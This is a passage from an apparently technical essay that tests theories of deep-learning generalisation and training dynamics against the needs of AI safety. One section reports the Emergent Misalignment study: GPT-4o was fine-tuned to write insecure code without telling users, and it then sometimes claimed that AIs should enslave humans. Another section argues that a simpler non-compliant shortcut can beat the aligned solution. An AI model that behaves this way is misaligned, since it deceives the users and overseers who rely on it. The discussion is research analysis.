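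Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The results apply once training reaches a loss that is small relative to the network's departure from homogeneity. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) covers two optimisers that developers of large language models use in place of plain gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest single parameter instead of the Euclidean norm. Their proof assumes two classes, a smooth homogeneous network, a shrinking learning rate and a parameter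 direction that converges.

Two agents that fit the training data perfectly can behave in opposite ways outside it because they were trained with different optimisers. Suppose an agent's input is the constant 1 followed by three sensor readings, each giving the coin's direction as 0.5 or −0.5. Gradient descent from zero makes the weights proportional to the training input, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). When the coin is on the left, the output has the sign of 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the agent walks away from the coin. Adam makes all four weights equal, so the output has the sign of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the agent walks towards the coin.

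None of these theorems applies to ordinary language models, because the theorems assume separable data. The same words can continue in different ways, so no model predicts every next token of its training text correctly. Even the coin example is hard to analyse once the agent is nonlinear. Levine lists as an open problem how to calculate the probability that a trained two-layer network moves right instead of going to the coin, and the problem is open even for a network of width two.

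### The bias towards simple functions

Many researchers make the broader claim that networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions. Some of this bias exists before training, as we can calculate for a single neuron. Suppose
 the neuron has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. If the three parameters are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the neuron outputs yes for every input with probability 10.8%, and for every input except one particular input with probability 4.4%.

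Suppose a training set contains three of the four possible inputs, all labelled yes. Among random neurons that fit these labels, 71% also answer yes to the fourth input, compared with 50% if functions are drawn uniformly from all 16. This bias reduces error when the correct answer is yes, but increases it for some other functions. For example, a neuron cannot represent "yes if the inputs differ", so if that is the true function, every neuron that fits three of the labels gets the fourth wrong. Averaged over all 16 functions, the error rate on the fourth input is still 50%.

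Large networks also provide evidence of a simplicity bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that language models tend to generate simple sequences even when their weights are random. The compression bounds for trained language models support this too, since a network that learned an arbitrary function would have no short code.

Other evidence suggests that the bias is too loose to determine what a network learns. Networks can fit random labels on CIFAR-10, so the bias does not stop them from learning something complicated. Levine describes networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups, such as addition on a clock face. These networks build their answers from wave-like components, and which components they use varies with the random starting point.

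Even a perfect preference for simplicity can lead to wrong predictions when the training inputs are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter take the 16 strings of four bits and label each with its first bit. If the training set consists of the first eight strings in numerical order, every label is 0. The simplest function that fits is most likely "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings. If a coin toss had decided whether to include each string, the simplest fit would very probably be the true rule.

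Another difficulty is that people measure simplicity in different ways. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The norm of the weights is easy to compute but depends on how the network is written. For example, if a network computes f(x) = abx and the correct output is x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, but the squared norm is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Flatness, which measures how slowly the loss rises around a solution, has the same problem. For inputs with an average square of 1, the steepest curvature is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) recalls that a measure called the local learning coefficient avoids this problem, because smooth and reversible changes of coordinates leave it unchanged.

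### Singular learning theory

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameter settings and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that setting assigns to the data. The result is the posterior distribution.

Classical statistics assumes that there is a single best setting, at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. In neural networks, many settings often compute the same function, so the best settings form a curve or a surface, and theorists call them degenerate. Take f(x) = abx again, but suppose the right answer is always 0. The loss is then a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross. If a and b range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of all settings have a loss of at most 0.0001.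 For the bowl-shaped loss a² + b², the share is 0.008%, about 700 times smaller.

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of settings with a loss within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters less. For a bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2, so each parameter adds 1/2. For a²b², λ is 1/2, as if the model had only one parameter. A smaller λ means more settings are nearly as good as the best.

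This volume determines how much posterior probability a solution attracts:

1. With n examples, the posterior multiplies the prior weight of a setting with average loss L by e^(−nL).
2. Settings within about 1/n of the best loss keep nearly all of that weight.
3. These settings have a volume of roughly n^(−λ).
4. The region around the solution therefore has a total weight of about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ).

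The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. Watanabe proved the precise version for models that can represent the true distribution exactly and whose loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU lacks because of its corner. He also proved that the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about λ/n. For example, the error is about 0.005 nats when λ = 500 and n = 100,000.

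The formula implies that a worse solution can be preferred for a long time. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but its λ is 20 lower. The posterior favours A as long as

0.001n < 20 ln n

which holds until n is about 248,000. The switch is abrupt. At n = 100,000 the free energies differ by 130 in A's favour, which means odds of more than 10⁵⁶ to one. At n = 500,000 they differ by 238 in B's favour. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which would move the crossing point somewhat.

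### Estimates for language models

Theorists have calculated λ exactly for a few families of models, including deep linear networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent for settings near the solution w* that training reached. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimator for transformers:

λ̂ = nβ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

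The expectation is over settings w near w*, drawn so that settings with a higher loss are rarer. In practice, researchers draw them by gradient descent with added noise. The constant β controls how strongly the loss affects which settings are drawn, and its recommended value from Watanabe's theory is 1/ln n. For n = 1,000,000, this makes nβ about 72,000. If the average loss of the sampled settings is 0.001 above that of w*, the estimate is about 72.

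*Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that, in tests on the open Pythia language models, estimates of λ closely follow how far a model can be compressed. This links λ to the code lengths in compression bounds and suggests that the estimates measure a real property of the model.

Other studies track λ during training. Levine reports that the estimate jumps when a network forms a new piece of internal structure. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, review studies in which small transformer language models learned pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer phrases, and then induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions refined versions of the coefficient that researchers have used to track attention heads as they specialise. Levine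 also reports that related estimators have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model, but describes the validation of this research as preliminary.

*Patterning* (2026) comes closest to controlling selection. In one of its experiments, a network learns to check whether brackets balance, a task for which several algorithms are perfect on the training data. Reweighting that data to change the λ of each solution influenced which algorithm the network learned. However, the researchers had to know the competing solutions beforehand, and nobody has a list of these for a large language model.

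The estimates also depend on n, β and how tightly the sampling stays near w*. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without known values of λ, it is hard to tell whether the sampling has converged, and tuning it can be resource-intensive. λ is known mainly for models far simpler than transformers.

### How a simpler, unsafe solution could win

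Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula to argue that good training data may not be enough for alignment. Most alignment methods work by shaping the data, such as examples of good behaviour, human preferences or answers based on written principles. Even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss on this data, a model that behaves this way may have to represent many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, which would give it a large λ. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs may have a slightly higher loss but a much smaller λ, in which case the posterior favours the shortcut when there is too little data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that pruning and quantisation, which developers use to fit models onto phones, could make this worse because they trade accuracy for simplicity.

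The danger is greatest when the two solutions rarely differ on the training data. Suppose they differ on one example in a million, where the shortcut's loss is 1 nat higher. The average gap in loss is then 10⁻⁶ nats, and a shortcut whose λ is 20 lower stays ahead until n is about 396 million. If no training example separates the two, as with the coin, more data of the same kind will never favour the intended solution.

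The argument relies on the unsafe solution being simpler, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues do not measure whether it is. Honest answers may have the smaller λ in some cases, because a model that tells evaluators what they already believe must represent the evaluators as well as the facts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the theory as a proof of concept, which seems accurate. It shows that a specification with the right optimum can still produce the wrong model, but not how often this happens.

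They also argue against the view that trial and error will remain enough for alignment, as it has been for making models more capable. They point out that early steam engines came from tinkering too, but engineers needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right theory for alignment.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

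The free energy formula describes a posterior, but developers do not train large networks by sampling from one. The difference matters even in small examples. The dosing neuron that starts at w = 0 and b = −1 never moves during training, while a posterior has no starting point and gives such settings almost no weight once there are enough examples. With three sensors on the coin agent, gradient descent and Adam produce opposite behaviours from the same data. The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it cannot predict both results. The value of λ doesn't distinguish the two behaviours either, because it is 1/2 at every perfect fit of that linear agent.

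One mathematical reply, cited by Levine, is Khan and Rue's derivation of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Different approximations to the same rule give Adam and many other optimisers. But which of the coin agent's two behaviours training selects depends on the approximations, so the shared origin is little help in predicting it.

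The other reply is empirical. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a solution that generalises, which had a lower estimated λ, then converged to one that memorises the training tasks, which had a higher estimated λ. A posterior would move between these solutions in the same order as n grew, so more training steps may act like more data. This supports the general pattern, but it comes from one small task, and there is no formula for converting steps into n. Levine treats the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a central open question.

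### Unexpected generalisation after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a large language model can change its behaviour on tasks unlike the new training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not tell the user. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, many times each, and had another language model grade the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

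In one control, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect. In the other, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a computer security class. Misaligned answers then almost disappeared.

Like the coin agent's data, the original dataset fits more than one behaviour. A model could write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could act maliciously in general. Fine-tuning produced a mixture, with acceptable answers to most questions and malicious answers to some. One possible explanation is that general malice is the simpler solution, but this is a guess without a measured λ for each behaviour. UK AISI similarly criticises most explanations of failures outside the training distribution because they come after the fact and could not have predicted the failure.

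Theory meets the selection requirement only for linear models and a few similar cases. In those cases it identifies the learned function completely, so we can also work out what the function does after a shift, as in the coin example. This predicts the behaviour but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. For deep networks, the margin theorems leave many candidate functions, and singular learning theory predicts the function selected by a learning method that nobody uses at scale.

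The margin theorems address optimisation because they describe gradient descent, but gradient descent can take far longer than any real training run to reach the limits they describe. Singular learning theory partly meets the computability requirement, since researchers can estimate λ for models with billions of parameters, but they don't know how accurate the estimates are. The theory gives no bound on rare failures, because the free energy depends on the average loss. It also doesn't meet the structure requirement, because λ is a single number and cannot identify a model's beliefs. Levine leaves open whether solutions with a small λ have mechanisms that people can interpret.

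## Training dynamics and the proposal for a mechanics of learning

Theories of training dynamics try to describe directly the path that a network's parameters follow under gradient descent. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can write down the update rule and record every weight, gradient and loss value during a run. But the path is hard to analyze because billions of parameters affect one another at every step. Theorists have therefore looked for models simple enough to solve, and for quantities that stay predictable even when individual weights do not.

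### Solving a deep linear network

A deep linear network is an ordinary network without nonlinearities such as ReLU, so it multiplies the input by one matrix after another. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and computes f(x) = uvx. Suppose the right answer is sx and the inputs have an average square of 1. If the loss is half the average squared error, it equals ½(s − uv)². Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

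du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv)

These equations make u² and v² grow at the same rate, so weights that start equal stay equal. If a = uv is the strength that the network has learned so far, then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so a network with small weights learns slowly at first. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

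a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the starting value. It reaches half of s at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

Saxe and colleagues (2014) extended this to networks with many inputs and outputs, in work that Simon and colleagues call canonical. They split the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 reaches half strength at about t = 1.04, and one with s = 1 at about t = 3.45. At t = 2, the network has learned over 99.9% of the stronger mode and about 5% of the weaker one.

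Depth causes this ordering. In a single-layer network, the equation is da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches half strength at t = 0.69.

The model explains why the loss of a deep network can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, with one drop for each mode. It also suggests why stopping early can help. Suppose a third mode, with s = 0.1, comes from noise in the training sample. At t = 8 the network has almost completely learned the two real modes but only about 5% of the noise. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first, and that smaller initial weights and greater depth strengthen this tendency.

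Removing the nonlinearity greatly limits these networks, though. A product of matrices is another matrix, so no deep linear network can compute "yes if the inputs differ", however many layers it has. In the example, the deep and single-layer networks also end up with the same function, a = s, if trained for long enough, and depth changes only the order in which they learn its parts.

### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

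Another simplification keeps the network nonlinear in its input x but makes it linear in its parameters θ. It approximates the output near the initial parameters θ₀ by

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a single example (x′, y′), with half the squared error as the loss. The output at any input x then changes by about

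η K(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′)), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much training on x′ changes the output at x. For the dosing neuron, max(0, wx + b), the gradient is (x, 1) wherever the neuron is on, so K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. With w = 0 and b = 0.5, the neuron gives a dose of 0.5 to a patient at concentration 1 who should get nothing. One training step on this patient, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the dose by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. It also lowers the dose at concentration 0 by 0.05, although the step did not train on that concentration.

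A single neuron's kernel changes during training, because the neuron can switch off for some inputs. In a very wide network it hardly changes at all. Consider a network with N hidden neurons:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ cᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

At the start, the N random terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √N in size, so dividing by √N gives an output of moderate size. The changes during training do not cancel, because gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If each weight moves by δ, the output changes by about N × δ/√N = δ√N. To change the output by 1, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons, and about 0.001 in one with a million.

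As N grows without limit, the output can change enough to fit the data while each weight barely moves. The gradients depend on the weights, so they barely change either, and the linear approximation becomes exact in the limit. The network then trains like linear regression on a fixed set of features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), with one feature for each parameter. Training changes only the coefficient of each feature.

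This makes the whole training run easy to calculate. The errors on the training set split into independent parts, each with its own eigenvalue λ of the kernel, and after t steps the fraction of each part that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^t

At a learning rate of 0.1, a part with λ = 5 halves at every step, while a part with λ = 0.1 takes 69 steps to halve. The architecture, the initial weights and the training inputs fix every λ before training begins. The final function also has an exact formula, and theorists can predict the function's average test error from statistics of the data. Simon and colleagues found that such predictions closely match experiments.

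The drawback of this limit is that the network doesn't learn features. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues they all agree that it requires the hidden neurons' responses to a given input to change during training. In this limit, those responses stay the same.

Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, illustrates this limitation with an example. Each input has d coordinates, which are positive or negative at random, and the label depends only on whether the first two have the same sign. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike cannot favour the first two, so it has to account for every pair, of which there are 499,500 when d is 1,000. The number of training examples it needs grows roughly like d². A network that learns features can align its neurons with the two coordinates that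 matter. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that gradient descent on small batches does this in a two-layer ReLU network, using a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. But Telgarsky notes that the proof fails with the standard initialisation, or when the label depends on three or more coordinates.

### The mean-field limit and the scale of the output

Dividing the output by N instead of √N restores feature learning. If each weight moves by δ, the output changes by about N × δ/N = δ, so changing the output by 1 requires each weight to move by about 1, regardless of the network's width. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because they describe the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron individually. The initial output is zero in this limit, but it can grow during training.

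Similar behaviour appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. The larger network's output is the average of its neurons' contributions, multiplied by a constant α. With α = 30, the average needs to change by only 0.03 to change the output by 1, and the weights barely move although the loss falls. With α = 0.1, the average has to change by 10, and the weights grow and gather around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons. Theorists call the α = 30 behaviour lazy and the α = 0.1 behaviour rich.

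Changing the scale of the initial weights can have the same effect, and it can determine which function training selects. The coin agent provides a worked example. Let its input be the constant 1 followed by three sensor readings, which are 0.8 when the coin is on the right and −0.8 when it is on the left. As before, it trains only with the coin on the right, and a positive output means "move right". The agent is linear, but each of its weights has the form uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every u and v starts at the same value c. Woodworth and colleagues (2020) analysed models of this kind. Under gradient flow, the weight on input xᵢ is

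2c² sinh(4xᵢR)

where R is the error added up over the whole of training. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and almost exponential further out.

With c = 10, R stays tiny and the weights are proportional to the inputs. When the coin is on the left, the output is −0.32, so the agent walks towards it. With c = 0.001, R has to become large before the agent fits the example, and the exponential gives most of the weight to the largest input, which is the constant. When the coin is on the left, the output is now 0.73, so the agent walks away from it. The architecture, the training data and the update rule are the same in both cases.

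Theorists have no comparable formula for practical networks. Telgarsky describes the NTK as the only general tool, while the mean-field results rely on special data, two-layer networks and modified gradient descent.

The infinite-depth limit raises the same problem. In networks whose layers each add a correction to a running signal, theorists must shrink the corrections as depth grows. Dividing them by the depth makes the signal change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing them by the square root of the depth makes it follow a random path. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in these two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions, and that researchers don't yet know which limit matters more.

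Many theorists nevertheless believe that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. The hypothesis would be false if finite size provided a benefit that developers could not obtain in any other way.

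### Learning rates that transfer between models

The analysis of wide networks has produced one widely recognised practical tool, the maximal update parameterisation (μP). Before training, developers choose many settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Trying dozens of learning rates is feasible for a small model but not for a very large one. In the standard setup, the best learning rate depends on width, so a rate tuned on a small model may not suit a wider one.

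A rough calculation shows why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate. A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies N inputs, each of size about 1, by N weights and adds the results. The optimiser Adam changes each weight by about the learning rate, η, per step, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one step changes the sum by about ηN. At η = 0.001, that is 0.26 for a width of 256 but 8.2 for a width of 8,192, which would swamp the sum's previous value. Dividing the learning rate by 32 for the wider network keeps the change the same.

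μP specifies such a rule for every layer. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

The exponent c comes from theory and is −1 for the hidden layers in this example, while η₀ comes from experiments on a small model. Tensor Programs, the series of papers by Greg Yang and co-workers that develops the mathematics behind μP, shows that every workable choice of exponents leads to one of two limits. The features stay fixed in one limit, as with the NTK, and evolve in the other, which is the limit μP gives.

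Yang and colleagues (2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model. Simon and colleagues note that the theory is asymptotic and does not fully explain this success. It shows that the best settings stop changing at infinite width, but not why they stabilize at the widths used in practice.

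Theory also explains how the learning rate should change with the batch size, the number of examples in each step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, training follows almost the same path if the batch size and learning rate are both quadrupled and the number of steps is cut to a quarter. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate should scale with the square root of the batch size, so it should only double when the batch size quadruples.

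### The edge of stability

Standard analyses of gradient descent assume steps small enough that the loss falls every time. The limit on step size depends on the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). For a bowl-shaped loss ½λθ² with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate of 0.02, a curvature of 90 gives a factor of −0.8, so θ changes sign at each step but shrinks toward zero. A curvature of 110 gives −1.2, and θ grows about sixfold in size in ten steps. Gradient descent diverges on this loss when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 100 here.

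Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at every step. In each case the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed close to that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. Halving the learning rate doubled the level at which the sharpness settled.

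The two-weight linear network illustrates why training doesn't blow up. Let the loss be ½(4 − uv)² and the learning rate 0.12, so the boundary is at 16.7. The setting u = 4, v = 1 fits perfectly but has a sharpness of u² + v² = 17, so gradient descent cannot settle there. The setting u = v = 2 also fits and has a sharpness of only 8. Under gradient flow, u² − v² would never change. But each real step multiplies it by

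1 − η²(4 − uv)²

Jumping from side to side keeps the error 4 − uv away from zero, which shrinks u² − v² and lowers the sharpness. This continues until the sharpness is below 16.7 and the jumps die out.

Damian and colleagues (2022) gave a more general account of this self-stabilisation. Cohen and colleagues (2025) described the training path of realistic networks as a smooth flow, which follows the gradient while penalising sharpness, plus oscillations around that flow. According to Simon and colleagues, the predictions closely match experiments for several optimisers, but only when each step uses the full dataset. Large language models train on small random batches, and researchers have not fully extended the description to them.

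A good description of the path may reveal nothing about the network's behaviour. In the example, both settings compute the same function, so moving from one to the other changes only the sharpness. In larger networks, the path can affect how well the network generalises, but Simon and colleagues list the mechanism as an open problem.

### Scaling laws

The most influential regularity in deep learning is empirical. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the test loss of language models falls as a power law,

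L ≈ (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ and α are constants fitted to experiments. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduced the loss by about 16%, provided that data and computation were not limiting it. Halving the loss would have taken about 9,000 times as many parameters.

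Several theories explain why the law has this form. Under one theory, a task consists of many separate skills, and the network learns the most useful ones first, much as the deep linear network learns its strongest modes first. If the k-th skill contributes k^(−(1+α)) to the loss, the loss remaining after the network learns the first n skills is about n^(−α)/α, which is a power law. Other explanations are based on the geometry of the data or on the way networks pack many features into few neurons.

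Predicting an exponent is harder than explaining the shape of the curve. The skills theory would need a list of the skills in ordinary text and a measure of how much each contributes, obtained without first training the models. Simon and colleagues state that no framework can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, and they suspect that the exponents depend on the architecture and the optimiser as well as the data.

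Even a perfect scaling law would predict only an average, and a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million would change that average too little to show in a fitted curve.

Some empirical laws describe the inside of the network. In classifiers trained for long enough, the final hidden layer's responses to each class cluster tightly around a single point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Another regularity links the first-layer weights to how sensitive the output is to the input. For example, if the output depends on only two of 1,000 input coordinates, the first-layer weights concentrate on those two. Simon and colleagues describe this rule as heuristic and inexact, although its predictions are often very accurate.

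### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that these results are early parts of one theory, which they call learning mechanics. They sort the evidence into five kinds: solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and universal behaviour that recurs in very different systems. As an example of universal behaviour, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. There is also evidence that as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, though this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

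They want the finished theory to have seven properties. It should be mathematical, and it should be fundamental in that it starts from the equations of training. It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can test it, and comprehensive, so that it covers training, internal representations and final weights together. It should also be intuitive and useful, for example by reducing the need for hyperparameter tuning and providing rigorous foundations for AI safety work. Finally, it should be humble about its limits.

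Learning mechanics would predict coarse, average-case statistics of a network rather than worst-case bounds, much as the gas laws give the pressure in a container without tracking any single molecule. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture. That trade-off is reasonable for a science of training, but a verifier can't ignore special cases.

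Imbue, where Simon works, acknowledges in *learning mechanics*, its announcement of the paper, that no unified framework yet explains what trained networks will do. In *Quick Paper Review*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan (2026) doubts that learning mechanics would provide one even if it succeeded. He argues that it offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that a particular network has learned, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing that network. He also finds the practical results thin, because most of the research explains facts that people already knew and engineers told him that such theories had not helped them with language models. He makes an exception for μP but adds that people can also find such rules by experiment or with toy models.

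Chan softened part of this verdict a few days later. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026), he credits the mean-field and Tensor Programs research with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions. He still doubts the theory mainly because these results do not explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn. A commenter on the post made a related point about safety, that μP only keeps the size of a network's internal signals stable.

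Chan's objection about auditing seems right, and Simon and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the algorithms inside trained networks, to biology. Any help that learning mechanics gives with auditing would come through interpretability, whose methods depend on assumptions that researchers have mostly not derived from anything more basic. Researchers assume, for example, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that a few identifiable components carry it, that it is active on only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler parts.

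Such assumptions matter, for example, when testing a model for honesty. Researchers might try to infer B(q), the answer the model believes for a question q, by measuring its activity h(q) along some direction v. This method assumes that B(q) depends only on v·h(q), and it may fail on new questions if beliefs do not lie along a single direction. Researchers could judge when to trust the measurement if they had a theorem stating when training produces such directions, and with what error. Nobody has such a theorem, and Simon and colleagues list even a formal definition of a feature as an open problem.

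Fine-tuning may be a more immediate use. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the linear regime around their pretrained weights during fine-tuning. If that held for the insecure-code experiments on GPT-4o, researchers could in principle use the NTK to estimate how much each programming example shifts the answers to unrelated questions. They already use it to trace a model's outputs back to the training examples that influenced them. But both uses rely on approximations that have no guaranteed error limit for a model the size of GPT-4o.

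Research on training dynamics contributes more to the optimisation requirement than to the other five. Theorists can calculate the progress of training at any moment for deep linear networks and in the NTK limit. For realistic networks, they can describe the path that full-batch training takes but cannot prove how close it ends to the best possible solution. μP and scaling laws meet the computability requirement even for very large models, but they provide learning rates and average losses, which do not appear in any safety specification.

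As with the margin theorems, we can calculate exactly which solution training selects and how it behaves after a distribution shift only in solvable cases, such as the coin agent with its two initial scales. Predictions of average test error for kernel models usually assume that new inputs come from the training distribution. The laws about internal representations describe their overall geometry but don't identify a quantity that could represent a belief, so they don't meet the structure requirement. The requirement on rare failures is also unmet, since an average-case theory is not designed to meet it.

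## Regret bounds for systems that keep learning and acting

Average test error is defined over a fixed distribution of inputs, whether a bound limits it or a kernel formula predicts it. A system that keeps learning in use has no fixed distribution, because its users and weights change and its own actions affect which inputs it receives next. Online learning is the branch of learning theory that covers this situation.

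An online learner makes a decision in each of T rounds, finds out how much it lost, and adjusts. Nobody assumes that one round resembles another, and an adversary may even choose the losses. No theorem can promise a small total loss under these conditions, because the adversary could make every decision costly. Theorists therefore compare the learner with a reference class of policies. Regret is the difference

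R_T = L_T − min L_T(π)

where L_T is the learner's total loss, L_T(π) is the total loss of policy π on the same rounds, and the minimum is over the reference class. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as the best policy in the class. If every policy in the class is harmful, a learner with no regret can be harmful too.

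### Regret of order √T without a data distribution

Suppose a hospital has two dosing policies, each with a loss between 0 and 1 per patient, and doesn't know which will suit next year's patients. If it always follows the policy with the best record so far, an adversary who knows this rule can give a loss of 1 to the policy it is about to follow and a loss of 0 to the other. After a million patients, the hospital has lost 1,000,000. The two policies' losses also add up to 1,000,000, so the better one lost at most 500,000, and the hospital's regret is at least half a point per patient.

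Choosing at random avoids this. In the multiplicative weights method, every policy starts with a weight of 1. In each round the hospital picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees the loss ℓᵢ that each policy i would have had, and multiplies that policy's weight by e^(−ηℓᵢ), where η sets how fast it reacts. The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight:

1. The total weight starts at N, the number of policies.
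2. In a round where the hospital's expected loss is m, the logarithm of the total weight falls by at least ηm − η²/8.
3. If the best policy loses L* over all the rounds, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), so the total cannot end below that.
4. The logarithm therefore falls by at most ln N + ηL* altogether. Adding up step 2 over T rounds and rearranging gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the hospital slow to abandon bad policies, while a large one makes it overreact to individual patients. The best balance is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives a regret bound of √(T ln N/2). For ten policies and a million patients, the bound is about 1,070, or 0.001 per patient. The proof requires only bounded losses and random choices that the adversary cannot foresee, with no assumed probability distribution over patients.

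No learner can guarantee regret much lower than √T over T rounds. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two policies loses 1, every learner loses half the time on average. By luck, the better of the two policies loses about 0.4√T fewer rounds than that on average, so the learner's expected regret is about 400 after a million rounds.

Dividing the bound by T gives √(ln N/(2T)), the main term of the generalisation bound for a finite class. Dropping the assumption of a fixed distribution therefore requires almost no extra data, but the computation can be impractical. To choose among all networks with a billion 16-bit weights, the hospital would have to keep a separate policy weight for each of the 2^(16 billion) networks.

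Gradient descent avoids this by updating a single network. Its regret is of order √T if the loss is convex in the parameters, but for neural networks it is not. For example, the dosing neuron that gets stuck at w = 0 and b = −1 has a loss of 0.417 per round on the clinicians' examples, while the best setting has zero loss, so after a million rounds its regret is about 417,000.

### Actions that nobody can undo

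R_T compares policies on the rounds as they happened, including the effects of the learner's own actions. Suppose the hospital prescribes heavily for a month and its bacteria become resistant. Every policy fails from that point on, so the measured regret stays low. A policy that prescribed sparingly from the first day would have prevented the resistance, but R_T does not count this benefit.

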